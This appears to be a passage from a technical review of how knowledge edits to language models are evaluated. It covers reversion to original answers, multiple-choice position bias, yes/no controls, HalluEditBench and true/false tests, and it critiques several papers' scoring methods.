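$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}).$$

The model predicts each token late in the passage using all the correct text before it. That text can make a new fact easy to guess, which keeps the loss low, so the edit does little to store the fact firmly. In Qwen2.5, the loss before any editing fell towards the end of the passages, even though they present new facts throughout. The decline persisted when Wu and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't depend on later sentences being simpler. After editing, the models also answered fewer questions correctly about later facts.

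The remedy, FOVEATED, makes the earlier text less dependable while the edit is computed. It randomly shifts the preceding sentences' position information, which the attention layers use to judge distance, and restores the normal positions afterwards. This raised LoRA's hit rate on UnFine-UnKE from 43.8% to 56.8%. ROUGE-L on the single-fact questions improved in all 30 combinations of editor, model and dataset, by 4.4 points on average. In a smaller test with FT-M, the same sentence-by-sentence training without the random shifts gave almost no gain, which supports the explanation.

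Most of the loss still remains, and it isn't clear how much of it is reversion. Wu and colleagues write that edited models may hallucinate or return to prior knowledge, but they don't count the two separately. One model gave 1850 as Charles Alfred Pillsbury's birth year when the passage had 1842. This is a reversion only if the unedited model would also have answered 1850. Another model placed Sheffield in "the northern region of England", which is true but vaguer than the target, South Yorkshire.

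For a short edit such as Darrieux's, the only supporting text is the prompt and any earlier tokens of the answer. The same mechanism could still affect answers with several tokens. After an edit to "Horacio Coppola", the model may have learned "Horacio" properly but "Coppola" only as a continuation of it, so the edit works only if the answer starts with the first name.

### Letting edited models reason before they answer

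In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits one after another, let the edited models answer freely until they stopped on their own, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 16.6% of zsRE's edited questions correctly after editing with FT-M, and 18.7% after editing with AlphaEdit.

These low scores can't be attributed to the question format alone, because the test prompt also tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. Gao and colleagues' tests show how destructive that instruction can be. A long series of edits also damages the model, and MEMIT's score had fallen to 0.1% by the end.

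The more interesting finding is that further training recovered many of the edits. EtCon adds a stage called consolidation, which uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each edited question, the model writes $m = 8$ answers, and a set of rules gives each answer a reward $R_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j.$$

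Li and colleagues also applied this stage to other editors and to the unedited model. On zsRE, it gave these success rates:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Edited questions | Edited questions after consolidation | Rephrased questions | Rephrased questions after consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% | 15.5% | 52.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 38.7% |

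They interpret this as a gap between knowledge and behaviour, in which the edit stores the fact but the model doesn't use it when it writes freely. The best evidence for this is the row with no edit, where the same training barely helps. Going by the equation, that row may have a simpler explanation. If all eight answers are wrong, none receives the accuracy reward, so the training has no correct answer to reinforce. An edit only has to make the new answer appear occasionally for consolidation to amplify it. The fact therefore doesn't have to be fully stored, but an edit can be partly successful even when the model answers wrongly.

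Consolidation did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after AlphaEdit, which had destroyed the model by the end of the QAEdit series, and the score stayed at 0.0%.

When EtCon's own editing method replaces the other editors, the full procedure reaches 73.5% on zsRE and 67.1% on CounterFact with the Llama model. Format probably contributes to its lead. EtCon trains the model to give a step-by-step explanation followed by the new answer, and the test uses the same format. The other editors train the model to answer straight after the question, so the test differs from their training format.

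Two printed outputs show how reasoning can bring back an original answer. The edit changed the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, to the United States. In both outputs, the model wrote that he was born in Portugal and had managed its national team, and concluded that he was Portuguese. One output then gave the United States as its final answer but "corrected" it to Portugal, and the other listed both countries.

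These outputs come from versions of EtCon trained without one of its rewards, so they don't show how often ordinary editors fail this way. But the same reversion can also happen with other editors. The edit changed one fact and left the birthplace and career alone, and a model that reasons from those will arrive at Portugal again. A tester who reads only the final answer would miss the reversion in the reasoning, so the labels should cover everything the user can see.

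## Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers and asks for a letter. For the Darrieux edit, it could ask for her mother tongue and offer "A. French" and "B. English", and the edited model should reply "B". Unlike in free generation, the original answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it. The model also has to output a letter, whereas the edit raised the probability of the word "English".

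An edit cannot store the correct letter in advance, because "English" may be B in one item and A in the next. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer such items, cites Feng and Steinhardt's (2024) point that a model makes such associations in context, so they must exist in its activations and not in its weights. The model must retrieve "English" from the edited weights, match it to a printed option, and convert the match into a letter, so it can retrieve the edited fact and still give the wrong letter. Earlier work cited in the study found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct label and promote that letter.

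(The term "multiple choice" can mislead here. Pohl and colleagues use it for CounterFact's probability comparison, in which the prompt prints no options at all.)

### The SA-MCQ study

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, built a test called SA-MCQ ("self-assessment multiple choice question"). They used 1,000 zsRE questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before editing, they asked the model each question, had it write passages supporting its answer, and asked again with those passages in the prompt. They kept only the questions that the model answered the same way both times. This gives a direct record of the model's original answer, which most editing studies lack.

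One item is a question about who discovered 14 Irene, which is an asteroid. The unedited model answered "Aubert" and wrote a passage about a radioactive isotope. The edit installs the true answer, John Russell Hind.

They tested three editors, making the edits sequentially so that each change built on the earlier ones. AlphaEdit is the projection method that protects existing keys. RLEdit treats each weight update as an action in reinforcement learning and rewards updates that work. UltraEdit, which Gu co-developed, needs no training and no marked subject.

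The test question has the same wording as the edit, so rewording can't explain a failure. The printed template lists the original answer as A and the new answer as B, with an instruction to reply with only the letter. A second version adds "C. I am uncertain / not sure", with an instruction to choose it only if truly uncertain. The test took 0.88 minutes, compared with 1.82 for free generation and an estimated 651 for a judge model without parallel processing.

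The table gives success rates on the edited questions, in per cent. The last column is the share of items on which the model chose the new answer:

| Editor | Exact match with teacher forcing | Exact match in free generation | Judge model | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 | 41.9 |
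| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit does as well on multiple-choice questions as in free generation. RLEdit drops by about 31 points and UltraEdit by about 21, which leaves both close to the unedited model.

Gu and colleagues don't state whether the questions in the last column have two options or three. With two, guessing would score 50%, and every wrong choice would be a reversion because the old answer is the only other option. The reversion rate would then be 62.7% for UltraEdit and 20.6% for AlphaEdit. With three, guessing would score 33.3%, almost exactly the unedited model's score, and some of the wrong choices would be "uncertain" rather than reversions.

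The paper's text also states that RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did, and "uncertain" much more often. The table shows the opposite order. The text refers to a chart that covers both versions of the test, so the text and the table may describe different versions.

The unedited row is also odd, because the judge accepted 34% of the unedited model's answers as correct even though each item's original answer is supposed to differ from the new one. On those items, the model may have already known the new answer, or the "original" answer may be the new one in other words, and in either case the item can't show a reversion.

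Gu and colleagues then edited the same questions a second time, to false answers, and a third time, back to the true ones. After the second round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the false answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for RLEdit and 8.0% for UltraEdit. After the third, the rate of true answers recovered to 56.8% for AlphaEdit, 27.8% for RLEdit and 34.2% for UltraEdit, all lower than after the first round.

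### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues use the term *surface compliance* for cases where the edited model generates the new answer freely but doesn't choose it in SA-MCQ. They argue that in these cases the model copies the target output while its underlying memory stays unchanged. They call the reverse case, where the model chooses the new answer but doesn't generate it, *surface failure*.

The totals limit how common it can be. If the model generates the new answer for a share $G$ of the items and chooses it for a share $C$, then the share $S$ with surface compliance must satisfy

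$$\max(0,\; G-C) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(G,\; 1-C).$$

This gives a range of 30.6% to 58.1% of items for RLEdit, 21.2% to 58.5% for UltraEdit, and 0% to 20.6% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's totals are therefore consistent with no surface compliance. The results clearly show surface compliance in only two of the three editors, although the paper calls it pervasive.

These limits assume that both scores cover the same items, which is unclear from the appendix. According to the appendix, experiments that don't separate the two groups use only surface-failure items. But the model by definition chooses the new answer on every such item, so a score of 41.9% can't come from them.

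The paper's main chart also makes the gap look wider than it is, because it compares multiple-choice scores with the average of all three conventional scores, including the one measured under teacher forcing. For UltraEdit, that average is 68.3%, ten points above its free-generation score.

### Other explanations for the gap

A model that favours one letter can choose the wrong option even when it knows the answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models for this bias by comparing each model's accuracy on questions with different correct letters. With six models, they also moved every correct answer to the same position. On MMLU, llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. These are old models, and newer ones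 may be less biased.

An option's letter can affect a model's answer more than the option's position in the list. Zheng and colleagues measured how much gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label the first option, and 1.0 when they removed the letters. Asking the model to consider the options fairly did not help.

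Gu and colleagues did check option order, using three variants of their prompt on the unedited Llama model. Here is how often it chose the new answer:

| Version | New answer first | Original answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| With "uncertain" | 50.0% | 51.3% |

The order makes a difference of at most 2.3 points, so the unedited model has little overall preference for A or B. But the check covers only that model. Zheng and colleagues found that adding five worked examples to the prompt made llama-30B switch from avoiding C to favouring it, so a thousand weight edits could plausibly create a preference too. Because the template puts the original answer at A, a new preference for A would look just like reversion.

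The check also shows that the unedited model's score varies. The lowest of its four averages in the check is 38.4%, compared with 33.7% in the main table. This difference of 4.7 points is larger than the 3.6 points UltraEdit gained.

Another possibility is that editing weakens the model's ability to answer with letters. Results from Jung and colleagues suggest this can happen. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 0.604 in free generation but 0.434 on their four-option items. Their own editor, GLIME, scored 0.830 and 0.633. GLIME trains on each new fact together with ordinary, unrelated chat replies. When they removed the chat training, the free-generation score barely changed (0.826), but the multiple-choice score fell to 0.014.

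Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so this model's errors were systematic. It may have stopped replying with option letters, which would fit the loss of the chat training, or it may have chosen the original answer nearly every time. An accuracy score alone can't distinguish these cases. GRACE, which doesn't change the network's weights, scored 0.010 on the same items, and a return to the original answer is the more likely cause there.

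For the SA-MCQ results, weak letter-answering is a less convincing explanation. Gu and colleagues also ran the items with supporting passages in the prompt, and these runs work as a control on the format:

| Editor | Passage supports original answer | No passage | Passage supports new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.0% | 33.7% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 5.9% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 15.9% | 41.9% | 89.1% |
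| UltraEdit | 14.5% | 37.3% | 88.9% |

The figures again show how often the models choose the new answer. RLEdit's and UltraEdit's models still choose the right letter when a passage supports the answer. A model that always chose A couldn't do this if the new answer is at B. The models could still lean slightly toward A only when they have no passage. Reading an answer from a passage is also easier than recalling it, so this control can't show that the models would choose correctly from memory.

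Damage from many edits is also a weak explanation for the two low scores. The model edited with AlphaEdit got steadily worse on standard benchmarks as edits increased towards 20,000, yet AlphaEdit has the best multiple-choice result. In free generation, the model edited with UltraEdit answered unrelated questions about as well as the unedited one (16.7% against 16.2%). Making each edit on a fresh copy of the model would settle the question, but Gu and colleagues didn't do this.

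The remaining possible explanation is that printing the original answer cues the model to choose it. Including "Aubert" in the prompt may revive an association that would otherwise never have appeared in the edited model's output. The study can't measure this effect because every SA-MCQ item includes the original answer, which Gu and colleagues did on purpose to put the two answers in direct conflict. If the cue is responsible, the reversion is real, but it may occur only when the prompt includes the old answer.

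The option-order check therefore addresses only position bias in the unedited model, not the other explanations. On balance, the passages make it likely that RLEdit's and UltraEdit's edits are too weak to make the model choose the new answer when the original is printed in the prompt. This finding is useful without the stronger claim that the memory is unchanged.

The stronger claim, that the letter a model picks is better evidence of what it has stored than the text it writes, needs a baseline, because unedited models also answer inconsistently across the two formats. *RankAlign* (2025) studies this inconsistency as the generator-validator gap, the disagreement between the answers a model produces and the answers it judges to be correct. A mismatch after an edit is informative only if it is larger than the mismatch for unedited facts.

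The choice of layers might explain why AlphaEdit did so much better. In this study, AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* cites evidence that attention heads in the middle layers help determine which letter the model chooses. An early edit would take effect before those heads, whereas a late one might mostly raise the probability of the answer's words rather than its letter. This is speculative, since the editors differ in many other ways, but a tester could check it by applying one editor at different layers.

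### What a score of 60% can mean

Suppose a tester gives 100 two-option items to an edited model, and it chooses the new answer on 60. It is tempting to conclude that 60 edits held and 40 reverted. That is correct only if the model chose by content every time. These five invented models all score 60%:

| Model | Chooses new answer by content | Chooses original by content | Always replies "B" | Where the new answer is | Score |
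|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | Anywhere | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | Always B | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Always A | 60% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Half at A, half at B, in every group | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | B in 60 items | 60% |

The number of items on which the model prefers the original answer ranges from 0 to 40. Model 5's responses don't depend on the content, so its score reflects only where the tester put the answers. Shuffling the options across items isn't enough, because Model 4's 60% still includes 20 items that it got right by replying "B".

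Asking each question a second time with the options swapped reveals most of this. A model that chooses by content picks the same answer both times, while one that chooses by position repeats its letter and so picks each answer once. Model 2 gives the new answer twice on 20 items, the original twice on 40, and one of each on 40. Over both orders, it gives the new answer 40% of the time and model 3 gives it 80% of the time, although the two looked identical when each question was asked only once.

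Guessing is harder to detect. A model that guesses independently each time will choose the new answer twice on a quarter of the items, the original twice on another quarter, and one of each on half. So if it guessed on 40 items, only about 20 would be inconsistent. On those, it should repeat A about as often as B, while a model with a position bias would repeat the same letter on most of them.

### Rotating the options

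With more than two options, trying every order soon becomes expensive. Four options have 24 orders. Zheng and colleagues use a cheaper scheme called cyclic permutation, which puts each answer beside each letter exactly once and needs only four prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | English | German | Italian |
| 2 | English | German | Italian | French |
| 3 | German | Italian | French | English |
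| 4 | Italian | French | English | German |

If $x_r$ is the $r$-th of $n$ prompts and $\ell_r(i)$ is the letter beside answer $i$ in that prompt, the score for answer $i$ is its average probability,

$$\bar P(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} P\bigl(\ell_r(i) \mid x_r\bigr).$$

Under this rotation, a constant preference for one letter helps every answer equally. The rotation still lists French before English in three of the four prompts, so a careful tester would also run the list in reverse. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orders gave similar results as long as each answer was paired with each letter once.

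The average shouldn't replace the individual choices. An edit is more robust if the model picks "English" in all four prompts than if it picks "English" in two and "French" in the other two.

The tester should also read the model's reply, not just compare the probabilities of the letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust at multiple choice than scores based on the first token suggest. Reading the reply also catches answers such as "English" given without a letter, and replies that choose no valid option, which comparing letter probabilities would hide.

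### Varying the wrong answers

The other options, called distractors, affect both the guessing rate and the meaning of a success. Jung and colleagues print an item about an edit that moves the origin of jazz from the United States to Indonesia. The options are Indonesia, "uncertain", the United States of America and "jazz". A model can rule out "jazz" without knowing anything about music, because it isn't a country, which leaves at most three plausible options.

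*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) uses five options in random order: the old answer, the new one and three distractors. Its edits give household objects unusual uses; for example, a butter knife is used to tighten screws instead of to spread. After 50 sequential edits with AlphaEdit, a small Llama 3.2 model scored 93% on questions about the edited facts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

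The probabilities behind the choices are less impressive:

| Editor | Before editing | After 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

These are average probabilities of the new answer's letter among the five, so a model with no preference would give it 0.20. An option can win with 0.37 if the other four share the rest fairly evenly, so a model can score high with this little confidence. After 100 edits, three of the editors are barely above 0.20. Reddy and Kuo also report that the unedited model scored exactly zero on everything, including questions about other objects. The zeros can't serve as a baseline, because guessing would get a fifth of those questions right.

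For the Darrieux edit, a tester could use three sets of options:

| Options | Guessing rate | Use |
|---|---|---|
| English, French | 50% | Puts the two answers in direct conflict |
| English, French, German, Italian | 25% | Separates reversion from other wrong choices |
| English, German, Italian, Spanish | 25% | Removes the cue from the original answer |

If the model chooses "English" on 90% of such items without the original answer and on 50% with it, including the original answer is causing the drop. The model's choices in the second set will show whether it reverted to that answer. If the score is low even without the original answer, the edit did not carry over to choosing an answer letter. Changing the distractors from item to item also guards against a model that picks "English" only because it is the most familiar language on the list.

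### Facts that nobody edited

The last control uses the same format to test facts that the model knew before the edit and should still know. For the Darrieux edit, CounterFact's neighborhood prompts supply some of these facts, such as the mother tongues of Léon Blum and Montesquieu. The tester first checks that the unedited model answers correctly in free generation, then turns each fact into an item with the same layout and kinds of distractors.

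Both the edited and the unedited model should answer these items. Suppose the edited model chooses the new answer on 60% of the edited facts. If it gets only 62% of the known facts right and the unedited model gets 95%, editing has damaged its ability to answer with letters, and the 60% isn't good evidence of reversion. If both models get 95%, the shortfall is specific to the edited facts. If both get only 62%, the format was too hard for the model even before editing, and the tester should use another format.

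The filter for known facts applies to this format too, so the tester should drop any item on which the unedited model doesn't choose the original answer. In SA-MCQ, the unedited Llama model chose the new answer on a third of the items.

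## Yes/no and true/false questions

A yes/no question names one possible answer and asks the model to accept or reject it. For the Darrieux edit, the question could be "Is Danielle Darrieux's mother language English?", and the edited model should reply "Yes". A true/false test puts the same content in a statement for the model to judge. As in multiple choice, the model has to use the edited fact to produce a word other than "English", here "Yes" or "True".

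When the prompt names only the new answer, the correct reply is always "Yes", so a model can also get full marks by agreeing with every prompt, without retrieving anything.

### Three items for one fact

To catch this, a tester needs at least three items for each fact:

| Item | Right reply after the edit | Meaning of the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is Danielle Darrieux's mother language English? | Yes | The model rejects the new answer |
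| Is Danielle Darrieux's mother language French? | No | The model still accepts the original answer |
| Is Danielle Darrieux's mother language German? | No | The model accepts an answer it has no reason to accept |

German is the false control. Neither the unedited model nor a correctly edited one should accept it, so a "Yes" here suggests a general readiness to agree. These invented models show why all three items matter. The first three columns give the percentage of "Yes" replies over many facts, and the last gives the percentage of facts with three right replies:

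| Edited model | New answer | Original answer | False control | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit held | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Every fact reverted | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half held, half reverted | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Replies at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Always "Yes" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always says "Yes" gets a perfect score if the tester asks only about the new answer. Asking about the original answer as well reveals this bias, but the tester still needs a control to distinguish a half-reverted model from one that answers at random.

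Requiring all three right replies leaves little room for luck. If a model says "Yes" with probability $q$ whatever the question, it passes a fact with probability

$$q(1-q)^2 \le \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 14.8\%,$$

with the maximum at $q = 1/3$. Under this rule, no fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing can produce a high score.

The three "Yes" rates can also yield an estimate of reversion. Suppose the model holds the new answer for a share $h$ of facts, holds the original for a share $r$, and on the remaining share $g$ says "Yes" with probability $q$ regardless of the answer named. Then

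$$Y_{\text{new}} = h + gq, \qquad Y_{\text{original}} = r + gq, \qquad Y_{\text{control}} = gq.$$

Subtracting the control rate from the other two gives $h$ and $r$. Suppose a model accepts the edited answer (English) 70% of the time, the original (French) 45% and the control (German) 20%. Then about 50% of the edits held and, guessing aside, the model still accepts the original answer for about 25% of facts. The estimate assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to accept all three answers, so the control has to be as plausible as the other two. Swahili would be a poor control for a French actress, because a model could reject it without knowing anything about her languages.

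The relation should also allow only one answer. Some people have two mother tongues, and a model could reasonably accept both English and French for them. A birthplace or a capital city is safer. The unedited model should reply "No", "Yes" and "No" to the three items, because otherwise the fact can't be used to test for a change from the original answer to the new one.

*Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) turns statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, into questions that begin "Is it true that". For half the facts, it uses a small language model to negate the statements, which changes the correct answer to most of their questions to "no". A model that always answers "yes" therefore doesn't score well. But a question containing "not" also tests whether the model understands negation, which edited models often handle badly. Naming a different language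 instead of adding "not" avoids this problem.

### HalluEditBench

HalluEditBench, a benchmark of real model errors, makes the fullest published use of yes/no questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, 2025) built it because older datasets don't check that the model was wrong before the edit. On three of those datasets, unedited Llama2-7B already scored between 37.5% and 61.4%.

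The benchmark draws on 143,557 Wikidata facts across 26 topics in nine domains: art, business, entertainment, events, geography, health, people, places and technology. It excludes every case with several correct answers, such as the countries that have diplomatic relations with Canada. This also makes the "no" items fair, since the answer they propose can't be another correct one. Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B were then questioned on the remaining facts. Each got between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong, and the benchmark samples about 2,000 of these per model.

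Every edit therefore replaces a wrong answer that the model actually gave. GPT-4o wrote the test questions, including five types for generalization, and Huang and colleagues checked their quality by hand. In this record, Llama3-8B had wrongly named Pierrepont Hill:

| Type | Question | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
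| Yes | Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Yes |
| No | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | No |
| Multiple choice | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? (Mount Kilimanjaro, Mount Everest, El Cerro del Aripo or Pierrepont Hill) | C, El Cerro del Aripo |
| Reversed | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |

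The "no" item is the most useful for testing reversion because it contains the model's own earlier mistake, but its difficulty varies. For example, Llama3-8B had named "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat, so the item is "Was Fiat founded by Vincenzo?" A model could reject a bare first name without knowing who founded the company.

The study tested seven editors: FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and ICE. ICE is a simple version of IKE that puts the new fact into the prompt without worked examples. On the original questions, where every unedited model scores 0% by design, GRACE generally did best, followed by ICE, and FT-L did worst.

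Generalization looks very different. Huang and colleagues chart the scores for each question type and describe them in general terms:

| Editor | Generalization compared with the unedited model |
|---|---|
| ICE | The only editor with more than a slight improvement |
| FT-M, ROME, MEMIT | At most a slight improvement |
| FT-L, LoRA | Clearly lower on some question types |
| GRACE | Clearly lower on all five types |

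ICE has an advantage on yes/no questions because the new fact is in the prompt, where the model can read it. The average over five types also includes reversed questions, which aren't rewordings.

The unedited models score above zero on these question types, even though they got every original question wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucination depends on how someone asks the question. They may well be right, but a habit of agreeing would have the same effect on the yes/no items. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% on the "yes" type and 0% on the "no" type, which adds 20 points to its five-type average, and always answering "No" adds the same amount. Separate scores for the two types help to reveal such habits, but the benchmark has no false control, so it can't be used to distinguish a half-reverted model from a random one.

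### Why GRACE scores below the unedited model

With GRACE, the original network answers any question that doesn't match a stored entry. Huang and colleagues decoded at temperature 0, so those answers should be the same as before the edit. GRACE's lower score therefore means that some questions did match stored entries, which replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

This could happen with a yes/no item because the stored entry steers the model toward "El Cerro del Aripo". If the model outputs the mountain's name when the correct answer is "No", it gets no credit.

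The study's locality test supports this explanation. It measures how often the model's answer to another question about the same subject, such as what the capital of Trinidad and Tobago is, stays the same after the edit. An unused GRACE entry would leave every answer unchanged, but GRACE scored below 40% on both Llama3-8B and Mistral, so its entries evidently affected many questions unrelated to the edited facts.

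In Yang and colleagues' tests, GRACE seemed to have the opposite problem, since adding a short instruction stopped most of its edits from working. The two studies may have differed in how closely a query had to match a stored entry. A low GRACE score isn't necessarily a sign of reversion, so a tester has to read the replies to check for it.

### A test that counts only "Yes"

HalluEditBench also has a robustness test that shows the risk of one-sided items. After the edited model answers the original question, the tester tells it that its answer is wrong and asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point, repeating this for up to ten turns. The score is the percentage of "Yes" replies.

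With MEMIT and ROME, the scores on Llama3-8B and Mistral stayed high and nearly constant over the ten turns. On Llama2-7B, the scores fell sharply with every editor. The steady scores could mean that the edits held, but a model that had started answering "Yes" regardless of the question would score the same. Repeating the turns with Pierrepont Hill in the question would distinguish these explanations, because a model whose edit held should then answer "No" every time.

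### True or false with nine editors

Liu and colleagues also used a one-sided test, but their scores were low. They tested MEMIT and eight other locate-then-edit methods: AlphaEdit, PMET, EMMET, AdaEdit, NAMET, PRUNE, RECT and MEMIT-LTI. On each dataset, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, applying each batch on top of the previous ones. The comparison is generous to the editors because all of them were given AlphaEdit's technique for protecting facts edited in earlier batches.

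Each test item is a statement that combines the query and the new answer, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." For zsRE, the statement is a rewrite of the question and its answer. A system message tells the model that it is a strict fact-checker and must reply with one word, "True" or "False". The assistant's turn already begins with "Answer:", so the model only has to add "True" or "False".

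Here are the results for MEMIT, in per cent. Efficacy is exact match on the edit prompt, and Wiki-CounterFact is a set of false facts based on Wikidata:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, true/false | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 95.4 | 64.4 |
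| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 96.7 | 32.8 |

True/false accuracy is lower than efficacy in 67 of the 72 combinations of editor, model and dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that judging whether a statement is true should be about as easy as completing it. They take the gap as further evidence that the edits only tie the name to the new word.

This is plausible because these methods search for a value without rewarding the model for calling a statement about English true. After "Answer:", the same value might still make "English" more likely, which doesn't help when the reply has to be "True".

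It is harder to say how much of the gap the edits cause. AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact is 86.0% with Qwen and 95.6% with Llama, but its true/false accuracy is 31.2% with Qwen and 76.5% with Llama. The two models may differ in how readily they call a statement true, especially when instructed to be strict. The system message and chat template could also interfere with the edits.

Two controls would help. The first is a set of true statements that the unedited model should label correctly, such as that Montesquieu's mother tongue is French. If unedited Qwen labeled only 60% of these true under the same instructions, 37.3% would be much weaker evidence against the edits. The second is the false control, which no item in this test has.

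EMMET's results show why the false control matters even when a score looks good. On MQuAKE with Qwen, EMMET's efficacy is 38.2%, but its true/false accuracy is 74.1%, compared with 11.9% to 16.8% for the other eight editors. The model may find EMMET's edits easier to recognise than to produce, but it seems at least as likely that the edited model called almost any statement true, since EMMET badly damaged a Llama model in Park and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the new answer in each statement with an unrelated one would show which explanation is right.

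### Which way the exclusion rule moves the score

Liu and colleagues exclude from scoring any statement to which the unedited model replied with something other than "true" or "false", and any that the model labeled true both before and after the edit. They do this because the old answers listed in the datasets don't always match the model's own, so some "new" answers are ones the model already treated as true.

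Let $n_{FT}$ be the number of statements that the model called false before the edit and true after it, and define $n_{TT}$, $n_{TF}$ and $n_{FF}$ in the same way, with the second letter F covering any reply other than "true". The reported accuracy is

$$R = \frac{n_{FT}}{n_{FT} + n_{FF} + n_{TF}}.$$

The rule removes $n_{TT}$, a group made up entirely of right replies, and keeps $n_{TF}$, which comes from the same pool of statements that the model already accepted but contains only wrong ones. So it can only lower the score. Suppose the unedited model called 30 of 100 statements true and 70 false:

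| Before the edit | After the edit: true | After the edit: not true |
|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 10 |
| False | 28 | 42 |

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement | (20 + 28) / 100 | 48% |
| Only statements called false before the edit | 28 / 70 | 40% |
| The rule in the study | 28 / 80 | 35% |

The middle row is the fairest measure of what the edit changed, because it selects statements using only the replies from before the edit. The filter for known facts follows the same principle. The 10 statements that went from true to false are worth counting separately, because the edit apparently made the model reject an answer it had accepted.

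The study's rule can give an absurd score in an extreme case. If the unedited model calls all 100 statements true and the edited model calls 99 of them true, the rule drops the 99 that both call true, and the edited model scores 0% on the one left. The rule also doesn't correct for an edit that makes the model more likely to agree with any statement. A model that calls every statement true after the edit scores 100%, as long as it called at least one false before.

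The study doesn't report how many statements the rule removed, but we can work out how many it would take to explain the results. If $d$ is the share of statements called true both times, among those with a valid reply before the edit, the accuracy over all of them is

$$F = d + (1-d)R.$$

For MEMIT on CounterFact with Qwen, $R$ is 37.3%. If the rule removed a fifth of the statements, accuracy on the full set would be 49.8%. For that accuracy to match the efficacy of 93.4%, the rule would have to remove about 89.5% of them. On zsRE, removing a fifth would raise accuracy from 48.8% to 59.0%, and matching efficacy would require removing about 93%. Unedited Qwen is unlikely to have already accepted nine in ten of CounterFact's false statements. The rule probably exaggerates the gap between $R$ and efficacy moderately, but it didn't create it.

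### Negated prompts as a control

Liu and colleagues' negation test checks for the opposite mistake, in which the new answer appears where it shouldn't. After MEMIT edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model produced the new answer to 98.2% of CounterFact's edit prompts. When the prompt ended in "is not", it still did so 69.4% of the time.

This is a misplaced new answer rather than a reversion, because the original answer doesn't come back. A negated prompt can't reveal a reversion, because if the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with the original answer, "French", the resulting sentence is what the edit implies.

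The results vary more than the paper's claim of total failure suggests. On Wiki-CounterFact, the same editor and model gave the new answer after "is not" in only 6.2% of cases. The tables also have no baseline for the unedited model. Some unedited models might write "English" after "is not" too, since it is an obvious language to rule out for a French actress.

After an edit strongly links the name to the new word, the model can still reply "False" to a statement that makes the same link.

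### What a "false" reply establishes

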